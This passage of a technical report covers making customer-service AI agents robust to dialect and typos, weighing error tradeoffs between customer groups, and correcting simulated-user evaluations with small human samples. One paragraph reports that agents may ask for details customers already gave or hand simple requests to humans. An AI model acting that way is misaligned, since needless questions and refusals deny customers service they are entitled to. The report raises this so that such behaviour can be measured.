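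| Robust self-training with the same images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. But they also help an ordinary model, and the robust model was still 4.6 points less accurate on ordinary inputs than an ordinary model trained with them. The loss also depends on the type of perturbation. When the perturbations were rotations and shifts of the picture, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, even without extra images.

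The shop could try robust self-training, since it has plenty of unlabelled messages. It would have to check the labels the ordinary model gives to dialect messages, though, because any mistakes would become training data.

### Adversarial training that improved ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training has often given better results on text than on images. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the numbers that represent words inside a model. The method changes these numbers in several small steps that increase the loss, then updates the model using the average over all the steps. This takes little more computation than using the last step alone.

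Adversarial training raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and the stronger RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite accuracy drops of up to 10% and 15% on two image collections.

One likely explanation is that the perturbations discourage a model from memorizing its training examples. This fits RoBERTa's results, because RoBERTa gained 3.6 points on a grammar task with 8,500 training examples and only about 0.4 points on a task with 364,000. It fits BERT's results less well, because BERT's score fell on the task with only 3,700 examples.

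These gains are also weak evidence about dialect, because the altered numbers don't correspond to any text a customer could write. Developers may not need this method to get the benefit. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on logical reasoning, FreeLB scored exactly the same as a penalty for inconsistent answers, and the team dropped FreeLB because it took more computing time.

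### Measurements on newer language models

Several experiments with newer models found little or no loss on ordinary inputs. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* found that continued pre-training on noisy text largely preserved performance on standard languages. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026), adding dialect speech to the training data changed translation-style scores for standard Japanese by about 0.02 at most and improved them slightly on average.

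Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, trained open models on instructions with deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words. The share of altered instructions ranged from none to all. On ordinary inputs from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B varied by no more than 0.3 points across these mixtures.

Llama scored 63.0% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, when all the instructions were clean. When 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of them were noisy, it scored 66.0%, 62.7%, 62.9% and 66.2%. The score did not rise steadily with noise, which suggests that it was unstable.

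The gain in robustness was also small. On the most heavily altered version of MMLU, Llama's accuracy rose from 60.7% with clean training to 61.2% with fully noisy training. On the equivalent version of BBH, Qwen scored 50.6% after clean training and 54.8% when half of its training instructions were noisy. The original model had scored 54.9%, so the noisy instructions prevented a loss that clean training caused.

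In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) found that making older code-writing models more robust slightly reduced their performance on ordinary inputs. The table shows the average share of programming tasks the models solved.

| Fine-tuning | Ordinary prompts | Perturbed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| On unaltered prompts | 30.9% | 26.3% |
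| On perturbed prompts | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Almost all of the improvement on perturbed prompts came from fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning on perturbed prompts instead of unaltered ones raised the score on perturbed prompts by half a point and lowered the score on ordinary prompts by a full point. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model in the experiment, did worse on both, falling from 51.5% to 50.0% on ordinary prompts and from 45.2% to 42.4% on perturbed ones.

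Liu and colleagues nevertheless report a clear gain in robustness, which they measure as the drop in performance divided by ordinary performance. Based on the averages in the table, this ratio falls from 14.9% to 10.4%. If ordinary performance had stayed at 30.9%, the ratio would have fallen only to 13.3%. About two-thirds of the apparent gain therefore comes from doing worse on ordinary prompts. The Japanese study warns of the same flaw in its own ratio.

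Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *DiaLLM*. They trained three open models on text and transcribed speech from 18 varieties of English, then on general instructions. They tested the models on GLUE and on a version of it converted to AAVE, a dialect the training didn't target.

| Model | GLUE, before | GLUE, after | AAVE version, before | AAVE version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
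| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

After training, Qwen's score fell 4.4 points on standard English and rose 9.5 points on AAVE. Gemma's scores fell at least 9 points on both, but its robustness gap shrank from 10.0 points to 7.1, so a developer who looked only at the gap would conclude that the training had worked.

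Further training can make a model lose skills it already has (forgetting), but some of the loss may be reversible. Qwen's BBH score fell from 70.0 to 53.7, then rose to 74.2 after another round of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its GLUE score stayed at about 64. These figures compare each model with its starting point, so they don't separate the forgetting caused by the dialect text from what any further training would have caused.

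### Perturbations left out of the training

A repair for one kind of variation can also make a model worse at handling another, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes. Liu and colleagues found an example when they trained copies of StarCoderBase-1B, a small code-writing model, on different kinds of altered prompts and tested each copy on every kind. The alterations included character changes such as typing errors, word changes such as synonyms, and sentence changes such as a different tense.

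| Test prompts | Trained on unaltered prompts | Trained on character changes | Trained on word changes | Trained on sentence changes | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 21.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Character changes | 14.3% | 15.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word changes | 18.4% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Sentence changes | 18.9% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% |

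Training on character changes raised scores slightly on character changes but lowered them by 3.2 points on word changes and 2.3 on sentence changes. Training on word changes didn't help with word changes. The mixture gave the best balance, gaining 2.3 points on character changes and losing 1.1 on unaltered prompts. The test has only 161 tasks, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. Still, a shop that trains its agent on misspellings should then test it on dialect, paraphrases and ordinary messages.

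Accuracy on such benchmarks doesn't measure needless questions and refusals. An agent that has practised with incomplete messages may ask for an order number when the customer has already written "order 4471", or hand a simple request over to a human. In the experiment by Bao and colleagues, agents flagged about half of the details they had received as missing, so encouraging an agent to ask more could plausibly have this side effect. If the customer repeats the number, a check of the final database still records a success. The shop would have to count needless questions and refusals on complete, standard requests before and after the repair.

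### Steering a model towards dialect

Developers can also change how a model treats dialect without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tried activation steering on the six open models that had assigned higher probabilities to standard continuations of AAE tweets. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* used the same basic method to make simulated customers more impatient, but with a direction for impatience instead of dialect. To find the dialect direction, the researchers compared each model's activations on the openings of 7,000 tweets, each in AAE and in standard English.

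They added the direction in only four layers of each model. To choose these, they disrupted the AAE features with random noise, restored one layer at a time, and picked the layers that moved the model furthest towards AAE continuations when restored. They gave the layers with the largest effect the largest share of the steering, and set the overall strength with a number α.

The next table shows how strength affected Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. The second and third columns show how often it chose the continuation that matched the dialect of the opening. The fourth column shows its perplexity, which rises as the model loses fluency in standard English. The last column shows perplexity for Llama 3.1 70B.

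| Strength α | Chose AAE after AAE | Chose standard after standard | Perplexity of standard English | Same, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.2% | 89.1% | 26.5 | 15.5 |
| 0.4 | 49.3% | 89.1% | 29.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.6 | 58.8% | 88.3% | 28.7 | 15.5 |
| 0.8 | 66.5% | 75.9% | 41.7 | 15.5 |
| 1.0 | 70.4% | 68.1% | 45.2 | 15.5 |

Up to a strength of 0.6, Phi-4 chose AAE much more often with little damage to its standard English, but beyond that the damage grew quickly. Its perplexity on AAE text was 122 without steering, 111 at a strength of 0.6, and 140 at full strength, so strong steering also made the model worse at the dialect it was meant to improve. Llama's fluency in standard English hardly changed at any strength. Developers therefore have to tune the strength separately for each model.

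The researchers picked a strength for each model on one set of tweets and compared methods on another. With steering, models chose African American English (AAE) continuations after AAE openings 18 to 24 percentage points more often, compared with 6 to 12 points for fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. Steering increased the perplexity of standard English by less than 5% in five models but by 19% in Phi-3. LoRA affected standard English slightly less in five of the six models, though it also changed their preferences less.

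Three AAE speakers on the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. They found exaggerated AAE in 5% of the steered continuations, compared with 35% of the unsteered ones.

Changes in general knowledge and mathematics scores ranged from −1.5 to +2.5 points. The tests had only 500 and 200 questions, too few to rule out a real loss of a point or two.

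There is less evidence on understanding. Phi-4 gave the AAE and standard versions of a tweet the same sentiment label 86% of the time with steering and 74% without it. But matching labels can both be wrong, and none of these tests measures whether a steered agent would refund the right order.

### Weighing one group's errors against another's

Suppose 10% of the shop's messages are in dialect, and a repair lowers the agent's error rate on them from 20% to 12% but raises it on the other 90% from 5% to 6%.

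| Messages | Share | Errors before | Errors after | Change per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 10% | 20% | 12% | 8 fewer |
| All others | 90% | 5% | 6% | 9 more |
| Total | 100% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 1 more |

If s is the share of dialect messages, g the reduction in their error rate and h the increase for the rest, the total stays the same when sg = (1 − s)h. The break-even share is therefore

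s = h / (g + h) = 1 / (8 + 1) = 1/9, or about 11.1%

The same repair would lower the total error rate at a shop where 12% of messages are in dialect, even though its effect on each group is unchanged.

The same formula works for misspellings. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a typo rate of 5% lowered the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, from 91.3% to 86.5%. A repair that restored all of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean messages by 1 point would reduce total errors only if more than about 17% of messages contained that many typos.

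The shop is also more likely to notice the benefit than the harm. It needs about 170 dialect messages for each version of the agent before the fall from 20% to 12% exceeds two standard errors. It needs about 4,200 other messages for each version before the rise from 5% to 6% does. A test with 500 of each kind of message would probably detect the improvement and miss the harm.

Even exact figures wouldn't settle whether the repair is fair, because very different outcomes can have the same average. The repaired agent fails on 12% of dialect messages and 6% of the rest, for a total error rate of 6.6%. An agent that fails on 30% of dialect messages and 4% of the rest has the same total, so a shop that looked only at the total would have no reason to prefer the repaired agent.

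Reasonable principles also lead to different conclusions about the repair. It slightly increases total errors and violates a rule that no group may end up worse off. But it helps the worst-served group and narrows the difference between groups from 15 points to 6. The rule against making any group worse off also depends on which version came first. If the shop had started with the repaired agent, the rule would count against switching to the other one. Per 1,000 messages, that switch would prevent one failure overall but add eight for customers who write in dialect.

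An average also hides how often the same people are affected. Someone who writes in AAVE probably does so every time. If each failure is independent, a customer who makes five requests a year has a 67% chance of at least one failure at an error rate of 20%, and a 47% chance at 12%. For a customer who writes standard English, the repair raises that chance from 23% to 27%. Error rates also don't measure how serious each failure is. A refund that never arrives counts the same as one that arrives after a second message.

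## Correcting simulated results with a small human sample

The shop needs to know how often its agent succeeds with real customers to decide whether to release or repair it. Simulated conversations are cheap, but the Carnegie Mellon researchers found that most general-purpose simulators make the agent look too successful. Conversations with people don't have this bias, but the shop may be able to afford only 150 of them. Prediction-powered inference uses this small human sample to estimate the error in the average from the large simulated sample, then corrects for it.

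### The corrected estimate

The method requires some paired tasks, which a person and the simulator both attempt with the same version of the agent. With N simulated runs and n paired tasks,

corrected success rate = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

where f is 1 if the agent succeeds with the simulated customer and 0 if it fails, and y is the same for the person. The first sum covers all the simulated runs and the second only the paired tasks.

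Suppose the agent succeeds in 78% of 5,000 simulated runs. On 150 paired tasks, it succeeds 64% of the time with people and 76% with the simulator. The simulated success rate is therefore 12 points too high on those tasks, and the corrected estimate is 78 − 12 = 66%. This is 2 points above the human result because the agent's simulated success rate was 2 points higher on the full set than on the paired tasks, which suggests that the paired tasks were slightly harder than average.

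The simulated average has a standard error of 0.6 points, so a 95% interval around it would run from about 77% to 79% and exclude 66%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) built such intervals from uncorrected predictions in several scientific applications, and all of them missed the true value. The corrected estimate's interval is wider because it includes uncertainty about the simulator's error.

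How wide it is depends on the share of paired tasks, d, on which the two outcomes disagree:

standard error² = (d − 0.12²) / 150 + (0.78 × 0.22) / 5,000

If the simulated and human results disagree on 18% of tasks, the standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with 3.9 for the human sample alone. If they disagree on 30%, it is about 4.4 points, so adding the simulation makes the estimate less precise. The success rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the simulator predicts less accurately which tasks will fail with people. Running more simulations hardly helps. With 18% disagreement, increasing the number of runs from 5,000 to 50,000 would lower the standard error from 3.37 to 3.33 points.

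### Giving the simulation less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that determines how much the simulation counts:

weighted estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on all runs − simulated average on paired tasks)

In the example, this is 64 + 2λ. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, any weight fixed in advance gives the right answer on average, even if the predictions are biased. The weight with the smallest error is

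λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(f))

The covariance, Cov(y, f), is large when the agent tends to succeed on the same tasks with people as with the simulator. Here the best weight is 0.66 when disagreement is 18% and 0.34 when it is 30%.

| Method | Estimate, 18% disagree | Standard error | Estimate, 30% disagree | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 64.0% | 3.9 points | 64.0% | 3.9 points |
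| Simple correction | 66.0% | 3.4 points | 66.0% | 4.4 points |
| Weighted correction | 65.3% | 3.2 points | 64.7% | 3.7 points |

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses such gains as an effective sample size, the number of human results that would give equal precision without any predictions. With the weighted correction, the shop's 150 human conversations give the same precision as about 230 in the first case and 165 in the second. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning a study. For a standard error of 2 points, the shop would need about 580 human conversations if it used no simulated runs. Adding the 5,000 simulated runs would reduce this to about 380 or 530, depending on how much the simulated and human results disagree.

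*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions are worth using if their squared correlation with human results is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The shop's simulator scores 0.36 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. Arawjo developed the rule for models that grade answers, and a shop that finds human conversations very expensive might reasonably accept 0.36. It could also raise the correlation by running the simulator several times on each paired task and averaging the outcomes, which reduces their random variation.

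The weight has to be estimated from the human sample, which is a problem when that sample is small. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their intervals as always improving on those from human data alone, but their proof applies to large samples. For small samples of normally distributed data, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that the weighted method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human results. This threshold is 0.08 when n is 150 and 0.24 when n is 20. It is only a rough guide when each outcome is either success or failure.

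The method can also make a small sample look more precise than it is. In a test with protein data and 20 true labels, the intervals contained the right value only 87% of the time, even though the predictions were good. One solution is to set the weight using half of the human sample, calculate the estimate from the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

The same correction works for a model that grades conversations. Arawjo had six models score student essays on four topics. The models' average scores for individual essays agreed well with those of human raters. However, the scores falsely indicated a difference between topics (p = 0.0002), while the full set of human scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). After a correction based on 30 human ratings per topic, the difference in the models' scores was no longer significant.

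### Covering each group of customers

The correction is valid only if the paired tasks are a random sample of all the tasks. If the shop pairs only short, easy tasks, it will measure the simulator's error on those and apply the same correction to the rest. The participants also have to resemble the customers, because the method adjusts the simulated results towards the participants' results.

Even when the overall estimate is correct, the estimate for one group can be badly wrong. *Lost in Simulation* found that simulators fit some groups much better than others. Suppose 10% of the shop's customers write in dialect, the rest write in standard English, and the simulated success rate is 78% for both groups. If that rate is 10 points too high for standard English and 30 points too high for dialect, the average error is 12 points, and subtracting it gives the correct overall rate of 66%. But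 the true rate for customers who write in dialect is 48%, compared with 68% for the others, so using the corrected 66% for them would overstate their success by 18 points.

A random sample of 150 customers would include only about 15 who write in dialect, and the standard error of their success rate would be 13 points. The shop could instead recruit 75 people from each group, which would reduce that standard error to under 6 points. It would then have to correct each group separately and combine the results using the real shares of 90% and 10%. Averaging the 150 differences without those weights would give a correction of 20 points and an overall estimate of 58%.

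### When the simulated customer changes with the agent

Simulation error can also bias a comparison between two versions of an agent, because it cancels out only if it is the same for both. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why it may differ. A persona such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person undefined, and the model fills the gaps with whatever suits the conversation. The same persona may become a serious athlete if a health-coaching agent discusses exercise in technical terms, but someone less active if the agent speaks more generally. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

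In an experiment with people, chance decides who meets which version, and the version can't change who they were beforehand. Let x stand for the customer's unstated traits, a for the version and Y for the outcome. The average outcome is then

with people: Σₓ P(x) · E[Y | a, x]

with simulated users: Σₓ P(x | a) · E[Y | a, x]

In the second line, the mix of customers depends on the version. Suppose the old and new versions of the shop's agent each succeed with 90% of experienced online shoppers and 60% of inexperienced ones. The new version uses more technical language, and the share of simulated customers who act like experienced shoppers rises from 50% to 80%. The simulated success rate then rises from 75% to 84%, though real customers would see no improvement.

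To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about facts that the agent can't have changed, such as their citizenship or race. Each question goes to a separate copy of the conversation, so that the answers don't influence one another. The difference between the versions is

distance = ½ Σ_z |P(z | new version) − P(z | old version)|

where z runs over the possible answers. If 50% of the shop's simulated customers say they bought something online every month last year after meeting the old version, and 80% say so after meeting the new one, the distance is 0.30. Chance alone will produce a distance above zero. The shop can find out how large this is by comparing two sets of conversations with the same version.

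The remedy is to fill in the missing traits before the comparison:

1. After conversations with both versions, ask the simulated customers about a trait that could affect the outcome, such as their experience of online shopping.
2. For each persona, pick one answer at random from those given with either version.
3. Add that answer to the persona and start new conversations with both versions.
4. Measure the distance again, and add more traits if it is still large.

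Lin and colleagues tested this on six models, in opinion surveys and in conversations with an agent that recommended books or films, and found substantial drift in most cases. By the end of the surveys, the remedy had reduced the drift for most models. With the recommendation agents, it worked for many combinations of model and task but made little difference for others, especially with GPT-OSS-20B. Adding region, income, education and marital status as traits sometimes increased the drift, while adding questions closely related to the task usually reduced it.

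Lin and colleagues instructed one agent to speak well of a book or film and the other to speak badly of it. Most updates to a shop's agent are far less drastic and may cause less drift. The estimated difference between the agents usually stabilized after several rounds of added traits, but a stable estimate can still be wrong, and Lin and colleagues did not compare theirs with results from people.

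Paired human tasks can correct for drift too, but only if people try both versions. Suppose simulated success rises from 78% with the old version to 84% with the new one. If the shop reuses the old 12-point correction, it will estimate 72% for the new version. But if the simulator is 18 points too high with the new version, the true rate is 66%, the same as with the old version.

### Checks against real conversations

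A shop without paired tasks for every version can still check its simulator in other ways, each of which detects different faults.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run several simulators | Results that depend on one model's habits | Errors the simulators share, such as too much patience |
| Compare with human conversations kept aside for testing | Unrealistic length, wording and reactions | Whether the simulator favours the right version |
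| Compare which version wins | A simulator that picks the wrong version | How often the winner succeeds |
| Include abandoned sessions | Customers who give up early | Why they left |

The last row can make a large difference. If the success rate is 66% in the shop's recorded conversations, but a tenth of all chats ended after one message and were not recorded, the true rate could be as low as 59%.

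Tallam's three-part "hang-up test", proposed in Hindustan Times, combines most of these checks. Developers compare the simulator with records from the same product that were not used to build it. They split the records by language and by whether the customer finished the task, decide in advance how large a difference they will accept, and report the results next to every simulated success rate. Where no records exist, Tallam recommends a small live pilot. Tallam gives no data on how well a simulator that passes the test predicts results after release.

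A simulation that matches human results for one version may not match them for the next. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that a match in one setting can't rule out systematic errors in another. They cite a study of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found with people, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A shop that checks whether a simulation picks the winning version should therefore include some pairs of versions that worked equally well for customers.

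### Predictions compared with results after release

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulator against four versions of a support agent that the digital bank Nubank had already released. For each version, it compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones not used to set up the simulator. A language model scored both sets on the same five criteria.

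The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle, so it got five of the six pairs right. A simpler, prompt-only simulator ranked the best version last. This favours the first simulator, but only four versions were compared, and a random ordering would get at least five pairs right one time in six.

The better simulator would have failed a behaviour check, because customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations but in only 22% of simulated ones. The simulator also overestimated the worst version's failure rate, at 56% compared with 44% in real conversations. It could therefore help choose a version, but it could not show how often that version would fail.

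Nubank then used the simulator to develop a replacement agent and tested it on customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 points, and satisfaction rose sharply. In a later test, a new underlying model, chosen after more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 set-ups, raised that share by another 8.8 points without a significant change in satisfaction. However, the first test compared the new agent with an older one that handled fewer kinds of request, and neither test included the candidates ruled out in simulation. The results therefore don't show how much the simulator contributed or whether a better candidate was ruled out. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

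Online shops can check simulated shoppers against the results of years of past experiments. In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) had simulated shoppers browse two designs of the same shop on the e-commerce platform Shopify. In 77% of comparisons, the simulator correctly predicted whether the new design would make real shoppers add products to their carts more or less often. The personas came from earlier visits, so they contained no information about the outcome. Li and colleagues chose shops with plenty of traffic and large visual changes, and the simulator might do worse on smaller changes.

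Predicting the size of an effect is harder than predicting its direction. *UserArena* (2026) compared simulators with a live test of two ways of ranking products. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real change in clicks, five others reproduced between 0.4% and 30%, and two general models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, overestimated the change. All of them correctly predicted which ranking method would win, but this was a single test.

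A simulator that predicts only the winner can still make a live experiment more efficient. Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, require less evidence for the predicted result and more for the opposite one. In an ordinary test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a difference in either direction must exceed 1.96 standard errors. With moderate trust in the simulator, the thresholds become 1.78 for the predicted direction and 2.24 for the other, and the total risk stays at 5%.

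If the prediction is wrong, the test keeps at least half of its usual chance of detecting the real difference. For the shop, though, a wrong prediction usually means that the new version is worse than the old one, which is what the shop most needs to detect before giving it to every customer.
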